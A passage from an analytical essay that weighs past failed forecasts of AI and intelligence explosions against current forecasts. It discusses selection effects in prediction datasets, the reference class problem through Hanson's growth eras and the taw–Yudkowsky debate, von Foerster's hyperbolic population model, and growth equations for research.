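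Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular theories about these dates. The first is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan fell within five years of its end. They found some support for the second, that AI is always about twenty years away. About a third of the experts (21 of 62) and a larger share of the non-experts (13 of 33) placed it 16 to 25 years ahead.

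By 2012, 15 of the 95 predictions had failed, and these had placed AI about as many years away as the rest did. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer forecasters might be making the old mistakes. The similarity is a fair reason to question the forecasters' methods, but it is weak evidence about which forecasts will fail. A forecast of "twenty years" made in 1960 looks the same in this comparison as one made in 2010, even if the later one turns out to be right. And since human-level AI did not exist in 2012, every forecast that had come due by then had necessarily failed.

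The search also covered a small circle of people. In 2015 researchers cleaned the data for AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. They removed duplicates, summaries of large surveys and material that seemed to have been collected in a biased way, and they counted each person at most once within ten years. After a few additions, 65 forecasts were left. The ten-year rule is sensible, and applying it to the seven misses would leave four, two by Good and one each by Yudkowsky and Vinge.

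Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts into groups:

| Group | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| The earliest AI scientists, before 1971 | 5 |
| Futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s | 18 |
| People whom the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 | 23 |
| Other | 29 as printed, probably 19 |

The printed figures add up to 75, but the last one is probably a mistake for 19, which would make the total 65. The first three groups come to 46, or 71% of 65, which matches his remark that they make up about 70% of the collection.

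These groups overlapped socially with the people who did the searching. MIRI commissioned the database and had also created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and was a regular on one of the mailing lists. Muehlhauser thinks a search by people from the machine-learning community might have found quite different forecasts, and in his own reading he found several the database had missed. Forecasters who read one another's posts are also likely to make the same mistakes, so eighteen forecasts from one circle carry less information than eighteen independent ones.

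AI Impacts roughly estimated the size of one selection effect by comparing the dates people volunteered in public with the dates similar people gave in surveys. The survey dates were later by roughly a decade. The comparison is crude, because only about half of the surveys gave later dates and the widest gap, 23 years, involved a category with very few public statements. But the direction is consistent with people being keener to publish surprising views. Enthusiasm for the subject seems to matter too. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for researchers working specifically on general-purpose AI and 2051 for other AI researchers.

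Defenders of today's forecasts can excuse the old misses because they came from enthusiasts, while the wider field was more careful. But the people who now publish scenarios of an intelligence explosion also chose to make their predictions public. Anyone who discounts Good and Vinge as unrepresentative should discount today's most prominent forecasters for the same reason, and look at surveys. In the largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected predictions in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and checked whether willingness to take part had skewed the answers.

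### Examples chosen to fit

People also go looking for examples, such as coffee. In its simplest form, the argument is that people once worried about coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and so AI will be safe too. Scott Alexander has examined this comparison at length, trying to find an interpretation that makes sense.

People might cite a past false alarm to show that worriers can be wrong, but that refutes only a worrier who claims to be 100% certain, and few do. They might also cite it as part of a general pattern in which panics come to nothing. But there are also many cases in which people worried too little, such as tobacco and leaded petrol, so someone would have to show that false panics are more common. Alexander thinks that nobody has done this count and that it may be impossible in principle.

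The example might instead be one modest piece of evidence among many. Alexander says its value then depends on how the speaker found it. Suppose a hundred things help a country win a war, and someone arguing that Russia will beat Ukraine mentions that Russia has good tanks. If the speaker was searching for points in Russia's favour, the listener learns only that Russia is ahead on at least one of the hundred, which was practically certain anyway. If the speaker learned about the tanks by chance, the listener learns slightly more.

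For example, suppose there were 100 past alarms, and either 90 or only 10 of them were false. Someone who searches hard enough will find a false alarm in either case, so finding one doesn't help show which number is right. But an alarm drawn at random is nine times as likely to be false if 90 were false as if 10 were, so even one draw would help show which number is right.

Alexander then found the same flaw in an anecdote he had liked. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about the dangers of AI, tells how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of a way to produce one. Alexander had taken this as a helpful warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. He admitted that it has the same structure as the coffee argument. It shows that people were once wrong to think something impossible,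 and a motivated searcher could always have found such a case.

Ben Garfinkel was open about searching in this way. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* he set out to show that people should not give Yudkowsky's views on AI risk extra weight, and he labelled his examples "cherry-picked". He thought cherry-picking was normally bad practice, but fair when assessing someone who is already highly respected and often points to his own successful predictions.

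The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that doing original work leads to a mixed record. He argued that most people without one have never made a big claim, so counting errors favors those who say little. Oliver Habryka, whose reply goes through the examples one by one, was confident he could write a more damaging post about any other central figure in effective altruism, the movement to which most of the essay's readers belonged. He compared the nanotechnology forecast to an old school essay. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had called his 2001 forecast "only a guess", which is easily lost when the date is repeated on its own.

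Garfinkel rejected the comparison with a school essay because few students start an organisation and spend years of their lives on what they wrote about. He also used old forecasts because their outcomes are already clear. But in later reflections on his own essay, he conceded that he had used the examples that came to mind first, that they were "extremely plausibly a biased sample", and that failing to explain how he chose them was a significant oversight.

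Garfinkel's examples show that Yudkowsky has been confidently wrong about technology more than once, even though Garfinkel chose them deliberately. We can't tell from them how often Yudkowsky is wrong, because nobody has counted the forecasts that Garfinkel passed over. The selection also favoured Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate. Garfinkel mentions only in a footnote that Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

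### Forgotten successes

A success rate estimated from memory can be badly wrong if people remember misses more often than hits. Suppose people make 100 bold forecasts about technology and 20 come true, but the public remembers half of the misses and only a tenth of the hits. The public would then remember 40 misses and 2 hits, a success rate of about 5% rather than the actual 20%.

| Outcome | Forecasts made | Share remembered | Forecasts remembered |
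|---|---|---|---|
| Came true | 20 | 1 in 10 | 2 |
| Failed | 80 | 1 in 2 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | | 42 |

The true success rate is 20%, but the remembered rate is 2 in 42, or about 5%. Because a miss is five times as likely as a hit to be remembered, the remembered odds of success are 1:20 instead of the true 1:4.

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. People may forget successful forecasts because, once a forecast comes true, it soon describes ordinary life. In 1964 Isaac Asimov predicted that people would use the screens of their telephones for "studying documents and photographs and reading passages from books". Hardly anyone who reads on a phone thinks of this as a prediction that came true.

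But the bias can run the other way. Some forecasters are famous because they were right, and many keep a list of their successes. If the two memory rates in the example were swapped, the public would remember 10 hits and 8 misses, and the same forecasters would seem to be right 56% of the time. So someone has to score all the forecasts, including the dull ones, before a defender of bold forecasts can use selective memory as an argument.

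### Scoring whole sets of forecasts

Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems ... fine*, tried to do this by looking for forecasters who had thought reasonably hard about something like advanced AI and whose fame clearly did not come from accurate predictions. He chose the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their stories. He then asked Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, to find and score the predictions in the writers' non-fiction. He concluded that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

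Luu also drew his forecasters from a list someone else had made, Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and looked at those whose predictions were old enough to score. According to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, he concluded that the record is "overall quite bad", contrary to Karnofsky and Arb. He also took it as evidence against the long-range forecasting that people now do in the hope of helping future generations.

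Some of the disagreement comes from whose predictions each man reviewed. A novelist can become famous without making bold forecasts, but a professional futurist may need them to become well known. Luu's list could therefore contain more extravagant predictions than Karnofsky's, even though neither man chose individual predictions to suit his case.

Karnofsky and Luu also applied different standards. Karnofsky asked whether the writers did about as well as a thoughtful person would at a random task, and it was enough for his purposes that futurism is not hopeless. Luu wanted to know which prediction methods are good enough to help people choose what to work on now to address problems 10 to 50 years away. A forecaster who was right 40% of the time could meet Karnofsky's standard but not Luu's, without either of them being mistaken.

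Grading predictions leaves a lot of room for judgment, and Kurzweil is the clearest case. He put his accuracy at 86%, a figure his admirers repeat, while Luu put it at 7% for the same set of predictions. Armstrong and colleagues, who had volunteers assess the predictions in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, thought the results were surprisingly good but that Kurzweil's own assessment of his accuracy was badly off. When assessments of one man differ this much, a success rate for futurists in general depends heavily on who does the grading.

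Writing forecasts down before they come due removes the reliance on memory, but people can still misinterpret them. *2025 in AI predictions*, by jessicata, is a list of such forecasts. One reader complained about a forecast that seemed to predict Nobel-level discoveries by early 2027, when the forecasters had meant only tasks that a Nobel laureate could finish in hours, days or perhaps weeks. Anyone who scores that forecast from the short version will repeat the mistake made with Simon. Another reader found the list more interesting than the forecasts on Manifold, a prediction market, perhaps because someone had chosen what to include, but choosing forecasts this way also makes a list less representative.

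Even the harshest of these scores is above zero, so nobody can dismiss a new technology forecast by saying that such forecasts never come true. But Asimov's correct forecast of a telephone screen has little to do with runaway progress and does not make an intelligence explosion any more likely.

### A record of zero

Any event that can happen only once has a record of zero until it happens. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem dates from about 1637, and every attempt to prove the whole theorem failed until Andrew Wiles completed the first full proof in 1994. Armstrong and Sotala note that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem, because new insights are so hard to foresee.

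This example, like Russell's story about Rutherford, was chosen for how it ended. Inventors of perpetual-motion machines also have a success rate of 0%, and that won't change. A record of zero is consistent with an event being either impossible or late, so we need other evidence to tell which it is.

The record also looks worse at first than it will later, because the forecasts with the earliest dates come due first. In 1972 a survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would match adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. A critic who checked in 1992 would have found that every forecast that had come due was wrong, but those forecasts came from only about a quarter of the respondents. The largest group expected it to take more than 50 years, and they were right.

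Forecasts of an intelligence explosion with earlier dates come due first. Those by Good, Vinge and the young Yudkowsky count as misses partly because their dates were early, while Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 can't be judged yet.

However, correcting for selection effects cannot help a class of forecasts with no hits, and here that favours the sceptic. In the worked example, the correction multiplies the remembered odds of success by five, which makes a large difference to a broad class with a few remembered hits but leaves odds of zero at zero. People could not have overlooked an intelligence explosion, so there is no forgotten success to find. A fuller search of old journals and mailing lists would probably turn up more forecasts of one, and every forecast whose date has passed would be another miss.

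## What should an AI intelligence explosion be compared with?

Past failed forecasts count against the forecast of an AI intelligence explosion only if it resembles them. Choosing what to compare it with is difficult because any event belongs to many classes, and each class can give it a different probability. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach described it in 1949, and Alan Hájek gave it a modern treatment in 2007.

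Suppose an insurer wants to know whether a 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons will live to 80. Her chances look poor if the insurer compares her with other smokers, and good if it compares her with other marathon runners. A group of 60-year-old women who do both would fit her better, but it might contain only three people. An insurer with millions of customers can check which grouping predicts deaths most accurately. Nobody can run that check for an intelligence explosion, which has never happened and might happen only once.

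Forecasts varied widely with the choice of reference class in a debate that ran on the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong from 2008 to 2010. taw chose a class that put the chance of a "singularity" close to zero. Hanson chose one that pointed to a world economy doubling every week or two, probably starting within a century. Yudkowsky proposed a third, whose lesson was that people who expect things to go on much as before will look foolish. Yudkowsky and Hanson were also discussing different events, since by "singularity" Yudkowsky usually meant an intelligence explosion and Hanson meant a jump in economic growth.

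### Where the outside view has worked

The evidence for the outside view comes from much more ordinary predictions than that of an intelligence explosion. *Inside Outside View*, a LessWrong reference page, describes an experiment in which students expected to finish their essays well ahead of the deadline but finished, on average, one day before it. When the experimenters asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students said one day before the deadline, so they already knew what they needed to predict accurately but hadn't used it.

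In another experiment, people planned exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping, and expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, who only gave a date, expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, so thinking about the details had made the first group's predictions worse.

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky explains why the outside view works so well for predicting when students will finish their essays. A student has written many essays, the next one resembles them about as much as they resemble each other, and the same habits cause the delay each time. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel after many earlier draws. Students also find out within weeks whether a prediction was right, so anyone who doubts the method can test it.

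Kahneman's textbook team also met most of these conditions. *The Outside View's Domain*, an earlier post by Yudkowsky, points out that other textbook teams had faced the same sort of unforeseen delays. He contrasts this with Socrates' argument in Plato's *Phaedo* that death is like sleep, so the dead must come back to life just as sleepers wake up. People have observed plenty of sleepers, but sleep and death have such different causes that these observations are worthless as evidence about death.

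### Beliefs in a coming new world

taw put the singularity in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", called that class huge, and gave its success rate as 0%. Readers who disagreed were invited to find a convincing class in which a singularity looked likely. taw doubted that they would.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that taw's scepticism also belonged to a reference class, beliefs that the future will be just like the past, and that this class had a success rate of zero too. He is right over long periods. Someone in 1700 who expected the next three centuries to resemble the previous three would have failed to predict industrialisation, electricity and most of modern medicine.

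Another reader correctly objected that denying a singularity is not the same as predicting that nothing will change. Suppose 100 people in 1900 each predicted a different transformation of society by 2000, and five of the transformations happened. Anyone who predicted no change was wrong, but so were 95 of the 100 forecasters. The failure of the no-change prediction shows that big changes happen, but not that any particular one will.

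Other readers tried to raise the success rate by adding farming, mass production and penicillin to the class. They picked these examples in hindsight, whereas taw had asked about things that people believed would happen. A success in taw's class requires someone who predicted a new world that then arrived. Whether there are any depends on how literally one takes "new world". Some people foresaw parts of industrial society, but nobody who predicted paradise or the end of the world by a certain date has been right.

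taw's class has plenty of members, but it fails the other conditions. The prophecies in the Book of Daniel and a forecast about automated research have different causes behind them, and most prophecies named no mechanism that anyone could inspect. What the members do share is a human weakness for believing that one lives on the eve of something momentous. The record is good evidence of that weakness, and so a reason to give little weight to a forecaster's excitement. It says very little about what AI systems will do if they take over AI research. And even a perfect run of failures does not justify a credence of exactly zero, as standard methods such as Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of an event from a run of past trials, make clear.

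### Hanson's jumps in growth

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) compared the future with past changes in the speed of growth. He estimated world economic output over two million years and found that three eras of exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry, fitted it well. He added the growth of animal brains as an earlier era. Growth in each era had a roughly fixed doubling time and was more than a hundred times faster than in the era before.

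His forecast assumes that the next jump in the growth rate will be about as large as one of the earlier ones. In his preferred model, the industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. The farming economy doubled 246 times as fast as the hunting economy, so another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to 1.3 weeks. The other two jumps give similar results.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before | Next doubling time if that speed-up recurs |
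|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 152 times | 2.1 weeks |
| Farming | 909 years | About 246 times | 1.3 weeks |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 144 times | 2.3 weeks |

Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The precision depends on a doubling time of 6.3 years, which nobody has observed. When he wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years, and he expected industry to reach the 6.3-year doubling time at the end of a long transition with its midpoint in 2020. World output has lately grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years, so there is no sign of the faster growth yet.

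Hanson also fitted a simpler model, which uses the observed 15 years and splits the industrial era into two steps. It gave a next doubling time of between about three weeks (0.05 years) and four years. Later accounts have mixed up the two models. Yudkowsky's 2010 post attaches the "1-2 weeks" of the first model to the doubling times of the second. Hanson's own IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, starts from 15 years and speed-ups of 60 to 250 times and arrives at "a week to a month", but those numbers give roughly three weeks to three months. Even a doubling time of four years, or about 19% growth a year, would be a startling change, but the class supports a much vaguer forecast than the famous one.

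The date of the next jump is even less certain. By Hanson's count, the economy doubled about nine times in the hunting era, seven times in the farming era and ten times so far in the industrial era, so another jump already looked overdue in 2008. If the industrial era lasts for sixteen doublings, as the era of brain growth did, the jump would come around 2075. Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data from before 1900. His preferred model predicted that output would grow 22-fold during the twentieth century, and the simpler one predicted 35-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. He concluded that the method was worse at predicting timing than growth rates.

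The historical data behind these models are also thin. Hanson had 54 data points, and his figures for most of the hunting era rest on two population estimates, about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million some time between 1 million and 500,000 BC. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* complains that hardly anyone in this debate, Hanson included, systematically measures how well a model fits such noisy data. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson takes new archaeological evidence that stone-tipped spears and settled villages had early roots as a sign that farming arrived gradually, as his model requires. But a gradual start is compatible with many other models.

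The economist Michael Kremer's model fits a single accelerating curve to historical growth, on the assumption that more people have more ideas. *Phase Transitions and AGI* favors this model because it needs only one curve and because Kremer could check it against societies that had been cut off from one another. *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* finds that a smoothly accelerating curve and Hanson's separate jumps give similar forecasts of a dramatic acceleration this century. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kremer and Hanson both relied on one old set of population estimates.

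A bigger problem is that Hanson listed only changes that had raised the growth rate, so his class contains only successes, just as taw's contains only failures. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, Hanson notes that sex, language, writing and electronic computing look like big enough innovations but did not seem to change the growth rate at the time. A class of "major new ways to handle information" would include all four, and in that class a jump in growth is rare. Hanson's class can therefore suggest how large a jump might be if AI caused one, but not how likely AI is to cause one.

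He also wasn't forecasting an intelligence explosion. He expected the jump to come from computer copies of human brains, which companies could produce far faster than people can raise and educate children, and he expected growth to settle at a new steady rate. In IEEE Spectrum, he described scenarios in which one smart machine leads to a smarter one as interesting but unlikely any time soon. He has since had doubts about his scenario. He thinks earlier jumps came from better ways of spreading innovations, and copied brains would not obviously be one, so they may not belong in the same class as the causes of those earlier jumps.

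In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series failed to continue, Hanson put the chance of that between a quarter and a half.

### The origin of life and reference class tennis

Yudkowsky compares an intelligence explosion with the largest changes in how complicated things come to exist. Before life there was almost no design. Natural selection then began to produce it very slowly, and humans later produced it quickly. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he calculates that a mutation giving a 3% advantage needs about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, while a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. If self-improving AI is a third change of this kind, past economic growth is a poor guide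 to its speed.

He chose this class to show how easily people can find one that suits a conclusion they have already reached, and he did not want anyone to rely on it. Its two members are no more like each other than either is like AI. He called picking classes this way "reference class tennis". If AI takes off suddenly, people will say that it resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will say that it resembled farming, and if nothing happens, that it resembled the prophecies of Daniel. Each comparison will seem obvious afterwards, but that doesn't help anyone choose between them now.

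Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and accepted that his predictions would be weak and vague. His main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He once asked Kurzweil why his graph continued the same trend past the point where a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky argued in *The Weak Inside View* that human engineers had produced the trend, so chips ought to improve faster if minds that ran a million times faster took over their work, although he wouldn't say by how much.

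The Lucas critique in economics holds that a pattern in past data may not survive a change in whatever produced it. In 1976 Robert Lucas observed that a well-known trade-off between inflation and unemployment had held while the US central bank was trying to moderate inflation, but had shifted when the bank changed its policy. The false alarms are also a pattern in past data, from a period when people did all the AI research. That pattern may not hold if AI systems take over the research.

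One reader replied that computers already did much of the work of designing chips, yet the doubling had not sped up. Each generation of chips was harder to design than the last, so the industry needed better tools just to keep up. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know how to settle the disagreement. He also could not think of a historical case in which an extrapolated trend and a weak causal argument had clearly conflicted, so nobody can say which has the better record. Another reader complained that a prediction with no date can never fail. That is a real drawback, and it makes the weak inside view hard to compare with the false alarms, all of which had dates.

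Hanson objected that Yudkowsky relied on untested ideas such as "intelligence" and "self-improvement." He argued that new theories are easy to invent, and that people should show they work on familiar problems before applying them to the distant future. Yudkowsky's failed forecasts of 1996 and 2001 somewhat support this objection, since he derived both from theories about machines that did not exist. But both forecasts were bolder than anything the weak inside view allows.

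### "This time is different"

The sceptic's best reply to all such causal arguments is that people can nearly always produce one. In a 2008 blog post, Hanson warned readers to expect "excuses why the next singularity is also an exception". He thought people like the inside view because it lets them show off what they know. He gave the example of the internet companies of the late 1990s, which were supposedly exempt from the old rules of business, and recommended "a wary open mind".

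The experiments give Hanson some support. The students who expected to finish ten days early presumably had their reasons, and so did Kahneman's colleagues. But Hanson did not count how often claims to be an exception turn out to be wrong, and he chose the internet companies as an example because they had ended badly. His own forecast also needs an exception, because world growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, and anyone who extrapolated from only those years would expect no jump.

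Yudkowsky accused Hanson of using the outside view to end the discussion, by treating every further argument as a symptom of bias. Hanson answered that he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, and that the inside and outside views lie on a continuum. He thought the outside view uses simple categories with a known record, while the inside view uses less familiar categories and longer chains of reasoning. On that account, an argument that a case is an exception can succeed if its categories are sound.

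A reason to expect an intelligence explosion is weaker if the people behind earlier false alarms could have given it too. Good in 1965 and Vinge in 1993 could both say that computers were new and improving fast, so that reason is worth very little today. Neither could say, as people can now, that AI systems were already writing most of the code at a leading AI company. Anyone can verify this difference, but it may not be enough to cause an explosion.

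The narrowest reference class available is the seven missed forecasts of an intelligence explosion or of the machine that would start one. They resemble today's forecast far more closely than the prophecies or the invention of farming do, because most describe the same feedback loop. But they are mainly evidence about when such a machine will arrive, not what it would do.

### The length of human history

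In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), the essayist Freddie deBoer gives a reason for doubt that does not depend on the record of past forecasts. Copernicus removed the Earth from the centre of the universe, and astronomers now assume that we do not observe from a special place. deBoer argues that people should also assume that they do not live at a special time, and he criticises the historian Yuval Noah Harari and many others for believing that AI is about to transform human life.

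Freddie deBoer supposes that humanity lasts 300,000 years in total and that Harari lives for 100 of them, and asks how likely it is that those 100 years include the most important period in history. He gives the share as 0.33%, but Scott Alexander points out in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that it is 0.033%, or one in 3,000. The error weakens deBoer's own argument, since the correct share is ten times smaller.

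Alexander's main objection is that deBoer's calculation treats every century as equally likely to contain the event. That is reasonable for asteroid strikes, but important inventions do not arrive at an even rate. He thinks humanity came closest to destroying itself in 1983, during deBoer's lifetime, because of a false nuclear alarm in the Soviet Union. By deBoer's reasoning, that timing should have been an extraordinary coincidence.

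For some events, the chance is spread evenly over people instead of years. About 7% of all humans who have ever lived are alive now, so the chance that history's greatest playwright is alive today might be about 7%. For inventions, Alexander would spread the chance over technical and economic progress. He estimates that about 15% of all such progress, in proportional terms, has happened in deBoer's lifetime. There have been two changes as large as the one in question, the farming and industrial revolutions, so he doubles the 15% and gets about a 30% chance of another within a lifetime.

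The 30% estimate is less reliable than it looks. It rests partly on world output having tripled, from $40 trillion to $120 trillion, which Alexander counts as 20% of all proportional growth. But a tripling is about 1.6 doublings, only 6% of the roughly 26 that Hanson counted since the hunting era began. Using Hanson's count would lower the estimate to about 12%. The estimate also assumes that revolutions will keep arriving at the same rate per doubling, which is a lot to infer from two revolutions. Still, 12% is more than 300 times the corrected figure of 0.033%, mostly because the two figures spread the chance over different things, which is the reference class problem again, with centuries as the members of the class.

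deBoer has two better points, neither of which needs the 300,000 years. People have an obvious motive to think their own time important, and by many measures technical progress has been slower since about 1970 than in the century before. Alexander accepts the slowdown and says that his estimate allows for it. In any case, he treats such numbers as starting points that direct evidence can quickly overturn. A baby has only about a 0.05% chance of being born in Los Angeles, but one look at the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should settle the matter.

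deBoer's principle also concerns only when a transformation comes. If an intelligence explosion is going to happen in some century, that century will look just as improbable beforehand as ours does.

### The candidates compared

None of the proposed classes meets the conditions that made the outside view work for students. The large ones contain very different things, and the ones most like AI have few members.

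| Class | Members | Success rate | Main similarity to an AI intelligence explosion | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs in a coming new world | Religious prophecies, promised utopias, predicted apocalypses | 0%, according to taw | People expect a total change, often soon | Most had no mechanism that anyone could inspect |
| Dated forecasts of an intelligence explosion, or of the machine that would start one | Four by Good, one by Vinge, two by Yudkowsky | 0 of 7 | Most describe the same feedback loop | Each date passed before any AI could do research without people |
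| Jumps in growth | Animal brains, hunting, farming, industry | None can be calculated, because the list includes only jumps that happened | A large and lasting increase in speed | Growth settled at a new steady rate each time |
| Major new ways to handle information | Language, writing, electronic computing | None clearly raised the growth rate at the time | New tools for thinking and sharing knowledge | People still had to do the research |
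| New sources of design | Natural selection, human intelligence | None can be calculated, because both happened | A new process takes over the work of design | Neither was the deliberate work of engineers |
| Centuries of human history | 3,000 centuries, on deBoer's assumptions | 1 in 3,000 for the most important one | An explosion would have to fall in one of them | Inventions are bunched in the most recent centuries |

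## Why did earlier accelerations stop, and would AI researchers remove the cause?

Von Foerster's forecast failed, but the feedback loop it described was real. For centuries, world population grew faster as it got larger, and then it stopped doing so. This is evidence against an intelligence explosion if AI systems that do research would face the same obstacle that ended the acceleration in population, and much weaker evidence if they would remove it.

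### An infinite population by November 2026

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster's team reasoned that a larger human population might grow faster, because people can communicate and so join forces against nature.

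In its simplest form, their equation is:

N = C / (t₀ − t)

N is the number of people, t is the date in years, C is a constant of about 180 billion, and t₀ is the date on which the equation gives an infinite population. The population doubles whenever the time left before t₀ halves. With 200 years left, the next doubling takes 100 years, then 50, then 25, the same pattern as in Solomonoff's forecast. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, which, unlike exponential growth, reaches infinity in a finite time.

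The full equation raised (t₀ − t) to a fitted power of 0.990, so the simple version is almost the same. The estimate of t₀ was 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, give or take 5.5 years. The authors chose Friday the 13th as a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" (1960) argued that the trend in world population growth was old and stable. It calculated that Charlemagne could have used its equation to predict the doomsday date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It predicted that technology would keep feeding everyone, so that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. But the forecast assumed that growth would continue as before, and the paper urged people to prevent that by cutting the average family to just over two children.

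| Year | Population from the 1960 equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |
| 13 November 2026 | Infinite | 8.3 |

A feedback loop can break decades before the totals look wrong. The equation was still accurate in 1990, with the real population slightly ahead, but the acceleration had ended a generation earlier. Annual growth peaked at just over 2% in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%, whereas under the equation it should have passed 3% in the mid-1990s and kept rising.

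Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the curve to data from 10,000 BC to 2023. He found that simple hyperbolic growth describes only the three centuries from about 1700 to 2000, and that this curve reaches infinity in 2030 instead of 2026. The years before 1700 fit a much slower curve, which reaches infinity in 3130. On these figures, a forecast made in Elizabeth I's reign would have been about a thousand years too late, so the trend was less stable than von Foerster's team believed. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and the use of fossil fuels.

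He also replaces the infinite population with a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. This forecast deserves little weight because he chose a formula that has to peak in the year when the old one would have become infinite, and that falls about as fast as it rose. The world's population in November 2026, 8.3 billion, already exceeds his peak, although he used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than those of the United Nations.

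The philosopher David Thorstad uses the episode to argue, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), that many quantities grow rapidly for a while and then level off, so a period of acceleration is no evidence that it will last. This is a fair objection to extending an accelerating curve until it becomes vertical. But it doesn't explain why the acceleration stopped in this case, and that explanation matters more for AI.

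### More people, more ideas, more people

In Kremer's 1993 model, population growth and new ideas reinforce each other. Each person has a small chance of thinking of something useful, so twice as many people have about twice as many ideas, and everyone can use them. Ideas such as new crops or better ploughs produce more food from the same land. In poor farming societies, the extra food allowed more children to survive. The population grew until living standards fell back to where they had been, and the larger population then had more ideas.

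In this loop, the percentage growth of the population is proportional to its size, so dN/dt = N²/C, where dN/dt is the number of people added each year. The solution to this equation is von Foerster's formula.

The loop broke when extra output began going into higher incomes instead of more people. As families grew richer, they began to have fewer children than they could feed, and the world average fell from about five children per woman in 1960 to a little over two today, close to the number von Foerster's team had recommended. Even without this change, the loop could have sped up only so far, because pregnancy takes nine months and a child takes two decades to become a researcher, however rich the parents are.

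Scott Alexander argues that the same break ended the acceleration of the economy. For most of history, the world economy took less and less time to double, until about 1960. Industrial societies had by then learned to turn extra output into machines such as tractors, which can do the work of many farmhands but can't invent better tractors. Countries could still move a larger share of their people into research, but that share can't rise forever. AI might restore the link between output and the number of researchers, since a company could spend money on computers that run AI researchers, then use the earnings from their discoveries to run more.

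Alexander calls this very speculative, and it relies on the same thin estimates of ancient output as other long-run growth models. But it offers a reason the population loop ended, which the usual list of false alarms leaves out. People stopped turning wealth into more people, a limit that does not apply to software. Removing that limit does not guarantee that an AI loop would accelerate, because acceleration also depends on how much each extra researcher discovers.

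### The research equation

Economists describe this with an equation for the speed of progress:

dA/dt = c · L^a · A^p

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the number of researchers, and c is a constant that sets the units. The exponent a measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. If a is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If a is below 1, doubling the number has a smaller effect because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent p measures how earlier discoveries affect later ones. If p is 1, a fixed number of researchers improves technology by the same percentage every year. If p is below 1, that percentage shrinks as technology advances, because each further percentage point takes more work.

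Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, g:

g = c · L^a / A^(1 − p)

Suppose that p is below 1 and the number of researchers grows by n per cent a year. The top of the fraction then grows by a × n per cent a year, and the bottom by (1 − p) × g per cent. Progress speeds up while the top is growing faster and slows down while the bottom is, so it settles at the rate that makes them equal:

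g = a × n / (1 − p)

For example, if a is 0.5, p is 0 and the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology eventually improves by 2% a year. If the number of researchers grew faster, that figure would be higher, but it would still settle at a steady rate. If the number of researchers stopped growing, the rate would gradually fall toward zero. This model fits the past half-century in rich countries reasonably well. Acceleration requires the number of researchers to grow at a rising percentage rate, as the population once did.

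### When software does the research

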